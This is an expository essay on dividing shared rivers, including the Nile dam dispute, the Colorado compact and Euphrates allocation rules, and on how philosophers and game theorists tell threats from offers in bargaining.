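Where the law protects past use, a country can enlarge its claim to a river by building dams and canals before its neighbours do. Inspectors can't show that the claim is false, because the water does reach the fields. The neighbours may still object that the country had no right to take so much. Disputes over rivers are therefore often about what counts as a claim, which the division rules don't specify.

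### What can a claim rest on?

*The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers* (Martínez and Moreno-Ternero, 2026) describes two extreme principles. Under *absolute territorial sovereignty*, also called the Harmon doctrine, a country may use any water that enters the river on its territory, regardless of the effects downstream. Under *territorial integrity*, a country may not change the river's natural flow if this affects the water in another country. Upstream countries tend to prefer the first principle, while downstream countries tend to prefer the second.

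*Prior appropriation*, which much of the American West follows, gives the better right to whoever used the water first, as long as they keep using it. Under *equitable and reasonable use*, every country on the river is entitled to a fair share, and the date of first use is only one of many considerations.

On most rivers, absolute sovereignty roughly describes the disagreement point. If talks fail, an upstream country can use the water, and its downstream neighbours can't do the same in return. Appeals to past use and to equity are both attempts to move the division away from that point.

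### Equitable use and the duty not to cause harm

In 1997, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the *UN Watercourses Convention*, a global treaty on the use of shared rivers for purposes other than navigation. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 5 obliges each country to use a shared river in an equitable and reasonable manner, and to take part in developing and protecting it.
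- Article 6 lists factors for judging what is equitable. They include geography and climate, social and economic needs, the population that depends on the river, effects on other countries, existing and potential uses, conservation, and the available alternatives. No factor has a fixed weight.
- Article 7 obliges countries to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to others on the river. A country that causes such harm anyway, without an agreement allowing the use, must try to eliminate or reduce it, "having due regard" for Articles 5 and 6, and discuss compensation where appropriate.
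- Article 10 gives no use inherent priority over another, unless an agreement or custom does so. Countries settle conflicts between uses under Articles 5 to 7, with special regard to vital human needs.

Suppose a river carries 100 units of water. Farmers downstream have long used 90, and the country upstream uses 10. After weighing all the factors in Article 6, a court might consider 70 for the downstream country and 30 for the upstream country fair. Under Article 5, the upstream country could then take another 20 units. But this would take water from existing farms, which looks like significant harm under Article 7. If Article 7 prevails, the downstream country keeps its 90 units because it was using them first, but if Article 5 prevails, its farmers have to accept some of the harm.

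The drafters knew about this conflict. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1994) required a country that caused harm despite taking due care only to consult the other country about whether its use was equitable and about possible adjustments and compensation. The final text requires more action against the harm but adds the reference to Articles 5 and 6. Many lawyers think this puts equitable use first, but the wording is loose enough for a downstream government to disagree.

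Downstream countries can also harm upstream ones by building canals. Each new canal establishes a use of the river that a later upstream project may unavoidably damage. The upstream country loses no water when the canal is built, but it may lose the chance to use that water later.

### How Egypt and Sudan divided the Nile

In 1929, Egypt made an agreement on the Nile with Britain, which then controlled Sudan and much of the land around the White Nile's sources. Accounts usually say it allotted 48 billion cubic metres of water a year to Egypt and 4 billion to Sudan. It also let Egypt block projects in British-controlled territory that would reduce its supply. Ethiopia was independent and took no part.

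Sudan rejected these terms after it became independent in 1956. In 1959, it made a new agreement with Egypt, which was planning the Aswan High Dam to store floodwater that would otherwise reach the sea. The two governments started from an average flow of 84 billion cubic metres, subtracted 10 billion for reservoir losses, and set aside 52 billion for established uses. Sudan got 14.5 billion of the remaining 22 billion, and Egypt got 7.5 billion. This brought Egypt's total to 55.5 billion and Sudan's to 18.5 billion, the figures both governments still cite.

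In effect, the two countries treated past use as a minimum and gave most of the new water to Sudan, which had used less. If they had divided all 74 billion in proportion to past use, Sudan would have received only 5.7 billion.

But Egypt and Sudan also divided the whole expected flow without the other countries on the river. If one of those countries asked for water, the two would consider the request together, and any amount they accepted would come equally out of their shares.

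The upstream countries wanted a treaty for the whole basin, and negotiators produced the Cooperative Framework Agreement, which opened for signature in 2010. It adopts equitable use and adds each country's contribution to the flow to the list of relevant factors. One clause remained unresolved. Most countries were willing to promise not to "significantly affect the water security" of any other, while Egypt and Sudan wanted the promise to cover "current uses and rights" as well. The agreement came into force in October 2024 without Egypt and Sudan.

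### The Ethiopian dam

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in 2011 and inaugurated it in September 2025. Its reservoir can hold about 74 billion cubic metres, which is more than Egypt's yearly share under the 1959 agreement. In 2015, Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan signed a declaration of principles that included both equitable use and the duty not to cause significant harm, so it left the conflict between these principles unresolved.

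Egypt has very little rain, and its farms and cities grew up around the river. Existing use, the number of people who depend on the water and the lack of alternatives all count in its favour under Article 6. Egypt worries most that in a drought lasting several years, Ethiopia might want to refill the reservoir just when Egypt most needs the water. So it wants binding rules on operating the dam, and it argues that a country shouldn't be able to take control of such a river first and negotiate afterwards.

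Ethiopia argues that about half of the river's inflow starts on its territory, by Martínez and Moreno-Ternero's figures, while it uses very little of the water. Many Ethiopians lack electricity, and turbines return the water to the river, apart from what evaporates or stays in storage. Ethiopia never signed the 1959 agreement and says it paid for the dam itself. It also has reason to fear that permanently promising to release fixed amounts would bind it to other countries' treaty and rule out irrigation projects it hasn't yet been able to afford.

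Sudan has interests on both sides. The dam can reduce floods and steady the Blue Nile's flow, which helps Sudan's irrigation and power stations. But Sudan's Roseires Dam stands only about 100 kilometres downstream, so a sudden release or an unannounced closure could do serious damage. Sudan needs daily information and safety guarantees more than a particular volume of water. It also has its own treaty share to defend, though it once rejected the 1929 volumes for much the same reasons Ethiopia now gives.

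In October 2026, Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, warned that Egypt would not accept any fait accompli that threatened its water security, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers* (2026). The United States again offered to mediate that month. American, UN and African Union efforts had all failed during the previous 15 years of talks, according to Africa Intelligence's *Trump envoy offers new mediation on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam* (2026).

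In a joint declaration on 2 November, Egypt and Sudan called for all their rights and uses under the 1959 agreement to be preserved. They also asked Ethiopia to return to the principles of avoiding harm, prior notification and consultation. The Rio Times' *Egypt and Sudan Press Ethiopia on Nile Dam* (2026) adds that they did not want other Nile countries involved in the dispute over the dam, but wanted talks on the Cooperative Framework Agreement to continue. Egypt also promised to support Sudan's unity, according to the text of the declaration in Sada El-Balad's *مصر والسودان تؤكدان وحدة الأمن المائي وترفضان التحركات الإثيوبية الأحادية* (2026). Sudan is in a civil war, so its position may reflect more than its interest in water.

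There is still no binding agreement on the dam, and its operation is now an existing use of the river. If past use deserves protection, Ethiopia can soon argue that its power stations and their customers deserve protection too.

### The Colorado: more promises than water

The seven American states on the Colorado River tried to prevent a race to build. California was growing much faster than the states upstream, and in 1922 the Supreme Court applied priority by date to a river dispute between two states. The slower-growing states feared that California would establish rights to most of the river before they needed the water. Later that year, negotiators for the seven states signed a compact that reserved 7.5 million acre-feet (about 9.25 billion cubic metres) a year for the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same for the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada).

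The negotiators relied on measurements from unusually wet years and assumed that the river carried more than 16 million acre-feet a year. A 1944 treaty promised another 1.5 million to Mexico, which brought the total in claims to 16.5 million. Since 2000, the river has carried only about 12 million a year on average. The claims now exceed its flow, just as creditors' claims exceed the assets in a bankruptcy.

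Fixed volumes made this problem worse because they leave the parties to argue about who bears the shortfall when an estimate turns out to be wrong. Percentages adjust automatically, and the Upper Basin states mostly used them when they divided their own share in 1948. Colorado, for example, gets 51.75 percent of whatever is available to the four states.

Priority by date, which gives earlier users the stronger claim, still decides many of these arguments within and between states. In 1968, Arizona, which was building later than California, needed federal approval for a canal to Phoenix and Tucson. To get it, Arizona accepted that the canal's supply would rank behind California's 4.4 million acre-feet in a shortage.

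The two basins disagree about what the compact requires. It bars the Upper Basin from reducing the flow to the Lower Basin below 75 million acre-feet over any ten-year period. The Lower Basin treats this as a duty to deliver that much water. The Upper Basin argues that it has not violated the compact if a warmer climate, rather than its own use, has reduced the flow.

The rules for sharing shortages expire at the end of 2026, and the states missed several deadlines for replacing them. Cohen's *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan* (2026) reports that the federal government published its final environmental study in July, after years of stalled negotiations. On 21 August the government adopted a ten-year framework with detailed rules only for 2027 and 2028. One reason for the urgency, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes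 Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), is that the two main reservoirs together held less water than at any time since the upper one began to fill in 1963.

Duhownik reports in *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts* that the plan cuts the Lower Basin's supply by 3.5 million acre-feet over two years and imposes no mandatory cuts on the Upper Basin. Arizona loses 760,000 acre-feet a year, and Nevada loses 210,000 of its 300,000. A proportional cut across the Lower Basin would have taken only about 70,000 from Nevada. Nevada sued three days after the announcement, and Arizona joined the case in October.

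The three Lower Basin states have offered to save more than 3.2 million acre-feet over the same two years under their own agreement. The federal government has made such savings easier by paying farmers and cities to use less water, but KJZZ's *Spending on Colorado River water conservation down by 70% under Trump administration* (2026) reports that funding across five major programmes fell from $675 million to $200 million between one 18-month period and the next.

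### How much does the choice of rule matter?

Researchers have applied the rules for claims problems to several rivers. Jarkeh, Mianabadi and Mianabadi (2016), in *Developing new scenarios for water allocation negotiations*, used the Euphrates, which flows from Turkey through Syria to Iraq. The river carries 35.6 billion cubic metres a year in their data, and the three countries claim 54.7 billion. The table gives the results of four rules in billions of cubic metres:

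| | Turkey | Syria | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the flow | 31.6 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Claim | 14.0 | 12.6 | 28.1 |
| Proportional | 9.1 | 8.2 | 18.3 |
| Equal awards | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Equal losses | 7.6 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Talmud | 7.6 | 6.3 | 21.7 |

Iraq gets 9.9 billion cubic metres more under equal losses than under equal awards, which is more than a quarter of the river's water. Syria gets nearly twice as much under equal awards as under equal losses.

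Jarkeh and colleagues ranked the rules from each country's point of view and chose the one whose three rankings differed least. That was the adjusted proportional rule, which gives Turkey and Syria 58 percent of their claims and Iraq 72 percent. But their test measures only how similar the rankings are, so a rule that all three countries ranked eighth out of eleven would get a perfect score.

None of the four rules in the table accounts for where the water comes from. *A new bankruptcy method for conflict resolution in water resources allocation* proposes a rule that counts each country's contribution to the flow as well as its claim, and tests it on the Euphrates. Whether contribution should count is part of the dispute, since arguing that it should is a milder form of claiming territorial sovereignty.

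### Why location complicates the rules

A bankruptcy court holds the money before it pays anyone, but river water reaches countries one after another, and a country can't receive water that enters below its border. Ansink and Weikard (2009), in *Sequential Sharing Rules for River Sharing Problems*, therefore divide the water step by step. At each step, the country furthest upstream shares its available water with all the countries below it, treated as a single claimant. This downstream group can claim only what its own inflow doesn't cover.

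On the Euphrates, Turkey starts with 31.6 billion cubic metres. Syria and Iraq together claim 40.7 billion, but Syria has 4 billion of its own, so their joint claim on Turkey's water is 36.7 billion. The proportional rule gives Turkey 8.7 billion and passes the other 22.9 billion to Syria. Syria adds its own 4 billion and divides the total with Iraq by the same rule, which gives Syria 8.3 billion and Iraq 18.5 billion.

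These results are close to the ordinary proportional division, but the results under other rules change a lot. Turkey now counts as one of two parties instead of one of three. Under equal awards, half of the water is more than Turkey claims, so it gets its full 14 billion, and Syria and Iraq get 10.8 billion each. Under equal losses, Turkey bears half of the shortfall and gets only 4.4 billion.

Ansink and Weikard prove that the step-by-step proportional rule gives each country at least as large a fraction of its claim as any country upstream, because no country shares its inflow with those upstream. They find no such general pattern for the other rules. They also show that under all four rules, a country never reduces its share by claiming more, so the method doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate claims.

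In 2002, Stefan Ambec and Yves Sprumont proposed dividing the benefits of water instead of the water itself, without using claims. In their model, no group of countries should get less than it could secure with the water from its own territory, or more than it could achieve if it also had all the water from upstream. The only division that meets both conditions gives each country what its participation adds to the benefits of the countries upstream, with side payments where necessary.

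Suppose all the water enters upstream and would be worth 50 to the upstream country alone, but sending some of it downstream would raise the total benefit to 80. After the downstream country pays for the water, it ends up with 30 and the upstream country with 50. Ansink and Weikard point out that this division assumes the country furthest upstream hopes for no more than it could get alone. They and other critics doubt that the downstream country should collect the entire gain.

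Martínez and Moreno-Ternero look for compromises between sovereignty and territorial integrity. Each country keeps a fraction of its own inflow and of the water that reaches it, and passes on the rest. They also consider an alternative in which a country shares its inflow equally with every country downstream. The table applies both ideas to the Nile, in billions of cubic metres:

| | Ethiopia | Sudan | Egypt |
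|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps all its own inflow | 52.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Each keeps half | 26.3 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Each keeps a quarter | 13.2 | 17.4 | 52.2 |
| Equal sharing with those downstream | 17.5 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| Estimated present use | 9.0 | 23.0 | 66.4 |

Every compromise in the table gives Ethiopia more water than it uses now and Egypt less. The figures are rough because the model ignores the large amounts of White Nile water that evaporate in South Sudan, and because the estimate of present use counts all the freshwater each country withdraws, from any source.

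Martínez and Moreno-Ternero also show that a rule of this type can reproduce present use if each country keeps a different fraction, with Ethiopia keeping 17 percent. But a rule with a separate fraction for every country could reproduce almost any division the river's course allows, so this match isn't evidence that the present division is fair.

### Security or a race to build?

The best argument for protecting past use is that people have organised their lives around it. A farmer won't plant an orchard if a neighbour can take the water in ten years. Taking water from an existing city usually does more damage than leaving a planned project unbuilt, because the city's residents have already spent money there and have nowhere else to go. Past use is also easier to measure than need or equity, which makes agreement easier between parties who don't trust each other.

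Protecting past use encourages countries to build too early. Suppose building a canal ten years before anyone needs it costs a country an extra 10, but secures water worth 20 that its neighbour would otherwise get. If only one country builds early, it gains 10. If both do, their shares stay the same and each wastes 10. Each does better by building early, whatever the other does. Prior appropriation can also discourage saving water, since a user who needs less may lose the right to the rest.

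Countries could limit the race by counting only uses that began before a certain date, or that began after proper notice to the others. The date would have to be earlier than anyone expected, or countries would rush to start new uses before it. But a cut-off date can't correct the results of an earlier race. Any date before 1960 would count most of Egypt's irrigation and almost none of Ethiopia's, partly because Egypt had the backing of a colonial power that controlled land upstream.

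The 1959 agreement avoided much of this difficulty because the new dam at Aswan made extra water available. Egypt and Sudan could protect every existing use and still more than quadruple Sudan's share. The Colorado has no such surplus, and neither does the Nile once Ethiopia's claims count, so a larger share for one party means a cut for another.

Protecting past use temporarily seems more defensible than either making it a permanent right or imposing equal treatment immediately. The case for protection rests on investments and habits, which don't last forever. Canals wear out, and farmers can change crops if they have enough time and money. An agreement could guarantee drinking water permanently, protect other existing uses for a few decades, and then reduce them in steps towards an equitable share, with compensation for those who lose water sooner. Egypt would get time to adapt and binding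 rules for droughts, and Ethiopia would not have to recognise the 1959 volumes as permanent.

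## When does a proposal count as a threat?

In a drought, Ethiopia could offer to release extra water from its dam if Egypt paid for it. This is an ordinary sale if Ethiopia has a right to hold the water back. But if Egypt already has a right to the water, Ethiopia is demanding money to stop withholding it, even though the proposal is the same.

Many people think a negotiator should never reward threats, because giving in to one invites others. To follow this rule, a negotiator must be able to tell threats from other conditional proposals. Nearly every proposal in a negotiation is conditional, and someone who refused them all could never buy or sell anything. Identifying a threat requires a *baseline*, the course of events with which the proposal is compared. A *threat* is a conditional proposal to leave the other party worse off than the baseline unless that party complies.

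### The robber, the salesman and the slave owner

The modern debate began with Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick's conditions for coercion are roughly that the coercer wants to keep someone from doing something and tells her that if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it worse for her than not doing it. She must also believe him and not do it, partly to avoid that consequence.

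A robber and a travel agent both tell someone what will happen if she keeps her money. We can tell a threat from an offer by comparing the outcome she likes less with the baseline, which here is what would normally happen. The robber is making a threat because he will hurt her if she keeps her money, and normally she could keep it unharmed. The travel agent is making an offer because he will give her no holiday if she keeps her money, and people don't normally get free holidays.

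*Coercive Offers* discusses a formal version of this test, which Steiner proposed in 1975. Let a be how desirable the recipient finds complying, b how desirable she finds refusing, and n how desirable the baseline is:

offer: a > b = n

threat: n > a > b

mixture of the two: a > n > b

*Coercive Offers* objects that an offer is still an offer even if the recipient would rather refuse it. The distinction depends on whether refusing leaves her below the baseline, as it does with a threat or a mixture of threat and offer.

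Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". His slave case shows that this phrase is ambiguous. An owner regularly beats his slave, and one day he proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. Suppose a beating is worth −10 to the slave, the task is worth −2, and neither is worth 0. If we predict from past behaviour, the slave can expect a beating, so the baseline n is −10 and the proposal is an offer. If we instead ask how the owner ought to behave, he should not beat the slave at all, so n is 0 and the same proposal is a threat.

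When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so he faces a threat. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines differ, and proposed letting them decide every case. But customers would like free electricity, so under Gorr's proposal a company that cuts off those who don't pay would be threatening them.

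Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses a two-part test for coercion with a moral baseline. The proposer must intend, if the recipient refuses, to leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition excludes trivial threats. Someone who only wants to avoid rewarding threats doesn't need that condition, but still has to know how well off the recipient ought to be.

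### Should bargaining start from what people can take?

Theorists face the same choice when they decide where a bargain starts. Buchanan (1975), in *The Limits of Liberty*, starts from what each party can hold by force. He imagines two people without law who want the same scarce good, and who each put effort into seizing and guarding it until more effort is no longer worthwhile. Buchanan calls the result the *natural distribution*. Both can then gain from a contract to disarm and respect each other's shares, because they stop wasting effort on attack and defence. In one of his examples, the contract raises their payoffs from 9 and 2 to 19 and 7.

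The terms of such a contract can be harsh. Someone who does better by stealing than by working will respect other people's property only if they first transfer something to him. If one side is strong enough to take everything, the weak may agree to work for the strong in return for slightly more than subsistence. Buchanan thinks we have to start from people's actual situation. In the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he denies that we can judge a particular community's legal order by idealised general standards.

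Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejects this starting point. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, quotes and criticises the main steps of his argument, which we can set out as follows:

1. Rational people will voluntarily keep an agreement only if it benefits them and its terms are fair.
2. A fair procedure produces fair terms only if it starts from a fair position.
3. A position is unfair if one party reached it by taking advantage of another, which means bettering itself through dealings that worsened the other's situation.
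4. To decide whether one party worsened another's situation, we ask how the other would have fared in its absence.

Gauthier concludes that bargaining must start from a position free of such gains. Under this condition, which he calls the *proviso*, people may worsen someone else's situation only when necessary to avoid worsening their own, and failing to help someone doesn't count as worsening their situation.

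Each party therefore brings to the bargain its own abilities, compensation for losses that others imposed on it, and possessions whose private ownership benefits everyone. These holdings can be very unequal. Hardin (1988) points out in *Bargaining for Justice* that the theory divides only what the parties gain over what each could have produced alone.

### The masters and the slaves

Gauthier illustrates the argument with a story about masters who hold slaves by force. One master notices that coercion burdens both sides. He proposes to free the slaves if they continue to serve voluntarily, which would make everyone better off. But once the masters give up their power to coerce, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving, since they agreed only in order to escape coercion.

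Suppose a master and a slave would have 35 each if they had nothing to do with each other, and 100 to share if they cooperated freely. Under slavery, the master gets 45 and the slave gets 5, because guards, beatings and unwilling work waste the rest. If they bargain from the slavery outcome and split the gain of 50 equally, the master gets 70 and the slave gets 30, which is more than he gets under slavery but less than the 35 he could get by leaving. If they bargain from 35 each and split the gain of 30 equally, they both get 50.

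Buchanan knew that people might break such contracts. He thought two people would usually keep theirs for fear of returning to conflict, but that larger groups would need enforcement. The master could threaten to restore slavery, and the slave would rather have 30 than 5. But the master would then have to keep some of his guards, an expense the bargain was supposed to save.

Gauthier says that unfair arrangements tend to be unstable and to depend on ideology, entrenched history or unequal technology. All three can last for a long time, so Buchanan's account seems better for predicting what people will agree to. Gauthier's is more useful for deciding which agreements to refuse.

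If slaves are willing to bargain from slavery, capturing someone eventually brings the master 70, compared with 50 from free cooperation. If they always refuse such bargains, capturing someone brings him only 45, so he does better to leave people free. But a slave he has already captured gets only 5 by refusing, instead of 30. Refusing also wouldn't deter a master who could get 60 from slavery alone.

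### Gauthier's measure of concession

To divide the gains from cooperation, Gauthier measures each party's *relative concession*:

(claim − payoff) / (claim − starting payoff)

Here, a party's claim is the highest payoff it can get when the other party gets only its starting payoff. Gauthier's rule picks the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

A party's relative concession is the fraction of its greatest possible gain that it does not receive. With two parties and a convex feasible set, the rule makes their concessions equal, which gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with the starting payoffs in place of the disagreement point. In the tariff negotiation between the European Union and the risk-averse candidate country, for example, each side concedes 38 percent.

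The measure doesn't determine which starting point the parties should bargain from. If the master and slave bargain from slavery, their claims are 95 and 55, and each concedes half of his possible gain by agreeing to 70 for the master and 30 for the slave. If they bargain from 35 each, both claims are 65, and each again concedes half by agreeing to 50. By this measure the two agreements are equally fair, although the slave gets 20 more in the second.

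### Four hard cases

Nearly everyone agrees that the slave owner has no right to beat his slave. The following cases are less clear. The table compares what three baselines imply about them: what normally happens, what the law allows, and how the recipient would fare if the proposer were absent.

| Proposal | Normal course of events | Legal rights | Proposer absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner of the only well refuses to sell except at a ruinous price | Threat, if he usually sells cheaply | Offer | Threat for a natural spring, offer for a well he dug |
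| Workers whose contract has expired strike for higher pay | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| A blackmailer asks for money to keep quiet about an affair | Threat, unless he would have told anyway | Offer, if he may lawfully tell | Threat |
| The holder of land seized long ago asks the victims' descendants for rent | Offer | Offer, if courts accept his title | Unclear |

If the law gives the owner of a water source full control of it, his refusal to let a thirsty traveller drink takes nothing that belonged to her. Without him, she could still have drunk from the source if it was a natural spring, but she would have found no water there if it was a well he dug. Nozick himself limited the owner's rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and that the same limit applies to an owner whose water hole becomes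 the only one because the others dry up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar example from David Zimmerman, in which an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive if the employer has been stopping her from building a boat, because he compares it with her situation without that interference. The encyclopedia suggests that it is the interference that coerces her, and that an employer who merely profits from her bad luck may be exploiting her instead. The well owner's price could likewise be exploitative without being a threat.

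Workers who say they will strike unless their wages rise are threatening their employer if the baseline is what he expects. He expects work to continue and will be worse off if it stops. But by that standard, a merchant who raises his prices is also threatening his customers. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) attributes this objection to Harry Frankfurt, who prefers to leave the proposer's own contribution out of the baseline. On that baseline, the employer has no labour, so the workers are offering to sell him theirs at a higher price. Their proposal becomes a threat if they have promised to work until the end of the year, because the employer then has a claim to their labour. It also becomes a threat if they block the gates to keep out replacements, whom the employer could have hired if the strikers were absent.

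Many legal systems forbid blackmail over an affair, even though revealing the affair and asking for money are often lawful separately. A baseline set by legal rights has trouble explaining why, because the blackmailer is entitled to reveal the affair and his demand therefore counts as an offer to sell his silence. A better baseline is the victim's situation if the blackmailer were absent, since the secret would then be safe and disclosure would leave the victim worse off.

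This comparison can also classify harmless proposals as coercive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Smith offers to stop watching television if Jones, who disapproves of it, pays him. Gorr accepts that his theory makes this coercive. Gauthier's proviso can distinguish Smith from a blackmailer who wants only money, because Smith would lose something he enjoys by stopping, while the blackmailer loses nothing by keeping quiet. Vinit Haksar and Mitchell Berman instead test for wrongful coercion by whether carrying out the threat would be immoral. To apply this test to blackmail, we have to decide whether a disclosure would be immoral even though it is lawful.

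A man who takes a field by force and then rents it back to its owner is plainly demanding money for what he stole. But after a century of sales and inheritance, the present holder may have paid an honest price for the field and built a house there. If the present holder were absent, some other buyer would probably have the field, so Gauthier's comparison gives the original owner's descendants little help. If we go back to the original seizure instead, we have to guess how the next hundred years would have gone without it. Buchanan's approach avoids this problem, but it gives the original robber's holding the same standing as anyone else's.

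### Does the baseline assume what it should decide?

If the baseline is what each party is entitled to, parties who disagree about their entitlements will also disagree about the baseline. Each can describe its own proposals as offers and the other's as threats, so using this baseline to identify threats seems to require already having an answer to the dispute.

Zimmerman (1981) raises a related difficulty in *Coercive Wage Offers*. Nozick denied that an employer coerces a worker who must choose between a bad job and starvation, on the grounds that the employer is acting within his rights. But Zimmerman notes that people usually object to coercion because it undermines freedom. If we have to settle everyone's rights before we can identify coercion, we can't use the coercion as evidence that those rights are unfair.

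Nozick's rule of using the recipient's preferred baseline doesn't resolve this, because both sides in a negotiation receive proposals. If each may choose the baseline for the proposals it receives, almost any demand counts as a threat.

Choosing Gauthier's comparison with the other party's absence is a moral decision, although the comparison looks more neutral because how someone would fare alone is a question of fact. Lehning objects that it lets people bring their natural advantages to the bargain although nobody agreed to this. Gauthier replies that any agreement needs a starting point, so some rights must exist before the agreement. The comparison also becomes harder to make as people's lives become more connected. According to Lehning, John Rawls thought it made no sense to compare what people produce in society with what they would produce without any cooperation.

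We could identify threats without appealing to entitlements by considering what the proposer would do if the other party were unable to comply, but this test would count much ordinary bargaining as threats. A blackmailer with no hope of payment might not bother to disclose anything, which suggests that he planned the disclosure only as pressure. Similarly, strikers with no hope of a raise might go back to work, and a shopkeeper who can't get her price might accept less.

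Wertheimer accepts that different questions may require different baselines. A court can decide whether someone broke a contract without deciding whether the whole distribution of property is just. The charge of circularity is weak when the parties settled the relevant entitlement beforehand. If a supplier has promised to deliver at 60 and now refuses to deliver for less than 80, the buyer can call this a threat without relying on a theory of justice.

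Lehning suggests that Gauthier's theory would be stronger if the parties agreed on their rights before dividing the gains from cooperation. But the agreement on rights would need its own starting point, and a party with an army would want to start from what it can hold by force. A baseline that counts only recognised entitlements also fails in the slave case, because the owner doesn't recognise the slave's claim to a life without beatings.

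## Does dividing by claims stop threats from paying?

Negotiators may never agree on which proposals are threats, so a way of dividing that makes threats pointless would help. Dividing by claims looks promising because claims depend on what happened before the talks, not on what someone could do if the talks fail, which is what gives a threat its force. To see how much claims help, we first need to know how much someone gains by making a threat without them.

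### What is a threat worth?

Most of the solutions described so far take the disagreement point as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cases where the parties choose that point. Each party first announces what it will do if the talks fail. These announcements determine the disagreement payoffs, and the parties then share what they gain by agreeing.

The result is simple if the parties can pay each other in money that both value equally. Let M be the largest total they can reach together, and let t₁ and t₂ be their disagreement payoffs. Splitting the gain equally gives the first party

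t₁ + ½(M − t₁ − t₂) = ½M + ½(t₁ − t₂)

Only the *difference* between the disagreement payoffs matters. Each party therefore picks the threat that puts its own disagreement payoff as far above the other's as possible, even if both payoffs are terrible. In this contest, one party's gain is the other's loss, so it has a definite value v, the lead that the first party can guarantee itself and the other can hold it to. The final payoffs are

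½M + ½v and ½M − ½v

If one party acquires a new threat that would harm the other by h and itself by k, and the other cannot counter it, the threatening party's share rises by ½(h − k). That party therefore gains whenever the threat would harm the other more than itself.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give an example in which this power is easy to miss. One party picks a row and the other a column, and each cell lists the row party's payoff first:

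| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

By choosing the top row, the row party ends up 1 ahead whatever the column party does. So v is 1, and the Nash division of the maximum total of 3 is 2 to the row party and 1 to the column party. The division is unequal even though the set of possible payoffs is symmetric and each party can guarantee itself an average of zero, which might suggest an equal split.

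Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call this division the cooperative-competitive value, or *CoCo value*. They split a game into a cooperative part, in which both parties receive the average of their payoffs, and a competitive part, in which they fight over half the difference. The CoCo value adds the best outcome of the cooperative part to the value of the competitive part. Suppose one party can either do nothing, which leaves both with zero, or make a sacrifice that costs it 1 and brings the other 3. The best average is 1, and the competitive part is worth zero because the party would do nothing there. Each therefore gets 1, so the party makes the sacrifice and receives 2 in return.

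Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten proposed different solutions for games in which the players choose their threats, but Kalai and Kalai show that these all agree with the CoCo value when two fully informed parties can transfer payoffs. They offer the CoCo value mainly as advice to an arbitrator and don't claim that it describes how people bargain.

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the value to larger groups and calculate what the power to obstruct is worth. If a large number of people can produce something only with a regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth 25 percent of the output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42 percent, but only 8.5 percent if either one's approval is enough. If a regulator who refuses for no good reason can expect a punishment equal to half the lost output, the value of her position falls from 25 percent to about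 6 percent.

All this assumes that people carry out their threats, but someone who gains nothing by doing so may not bother once the talks have failed. Osborne and Pitchik, in *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry*, point out that Nash's solution lacks a well-formulated account of how self-interested parties would reach it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give it a firmer basis by developing a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue. They also apply the reasoning to parties who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, for whom enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

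### One threat under four solutions

Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 to divide. Ann claims 80, Ben claims 60, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Ben then finds a way to hurt Ann at no cost to himself, and he threatens to use it if the talks fail, which would leave her with −40. Alternatively, he could make no threat and raise his claim to 80. The table gives Ben's share in each case:

| Solution | At first | With the threat | With a claim of 80 | With both |
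|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Constrained Nash (capped by claims) | 50 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Proportional | 42.9 | 46.7 | 50 | 56 |
| Claim-egalitarian | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

Under the Nash solution, Ben's share rises by half of the harm he can do. The constrained version caps his share at his claim of 60. The proportional solution still starts from the disagreement point, so the threat raises Ben's share from five sevenths of his claim to seven ninths. The claim-egalitarian solution subtracts 20 from each claim and ignores what would happen without an agreement, so the threat does not raise his share.

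Claims also limit how much Ben could gain from a worse threat. If he could push Ann down to −100, the Nash solution would give him the entire 100, while the proportional solution would give him 50. Under the proportional solution, no threat against Ann could get him more than the 60 he claims.

But the solutions that reward the threat least give Ben the most for raising his claim. Under the four solutions, the threat raises his share by 20, 10, 3.8 and 0, and the larger claim raises it by 0, 0, 7.1 and 10. In Gerber's family of solutions, the parties take equal gains or losses from a point some fraction α of the way from the disagreement point to the claims point. When they are dividing money, each unit of harm that Ben can threaten adds (1 − α)/2 to his share, and each unit he adds to his claim adds α/2. The two rewards add up to one half, so reducing one increases the other by the same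 amount.

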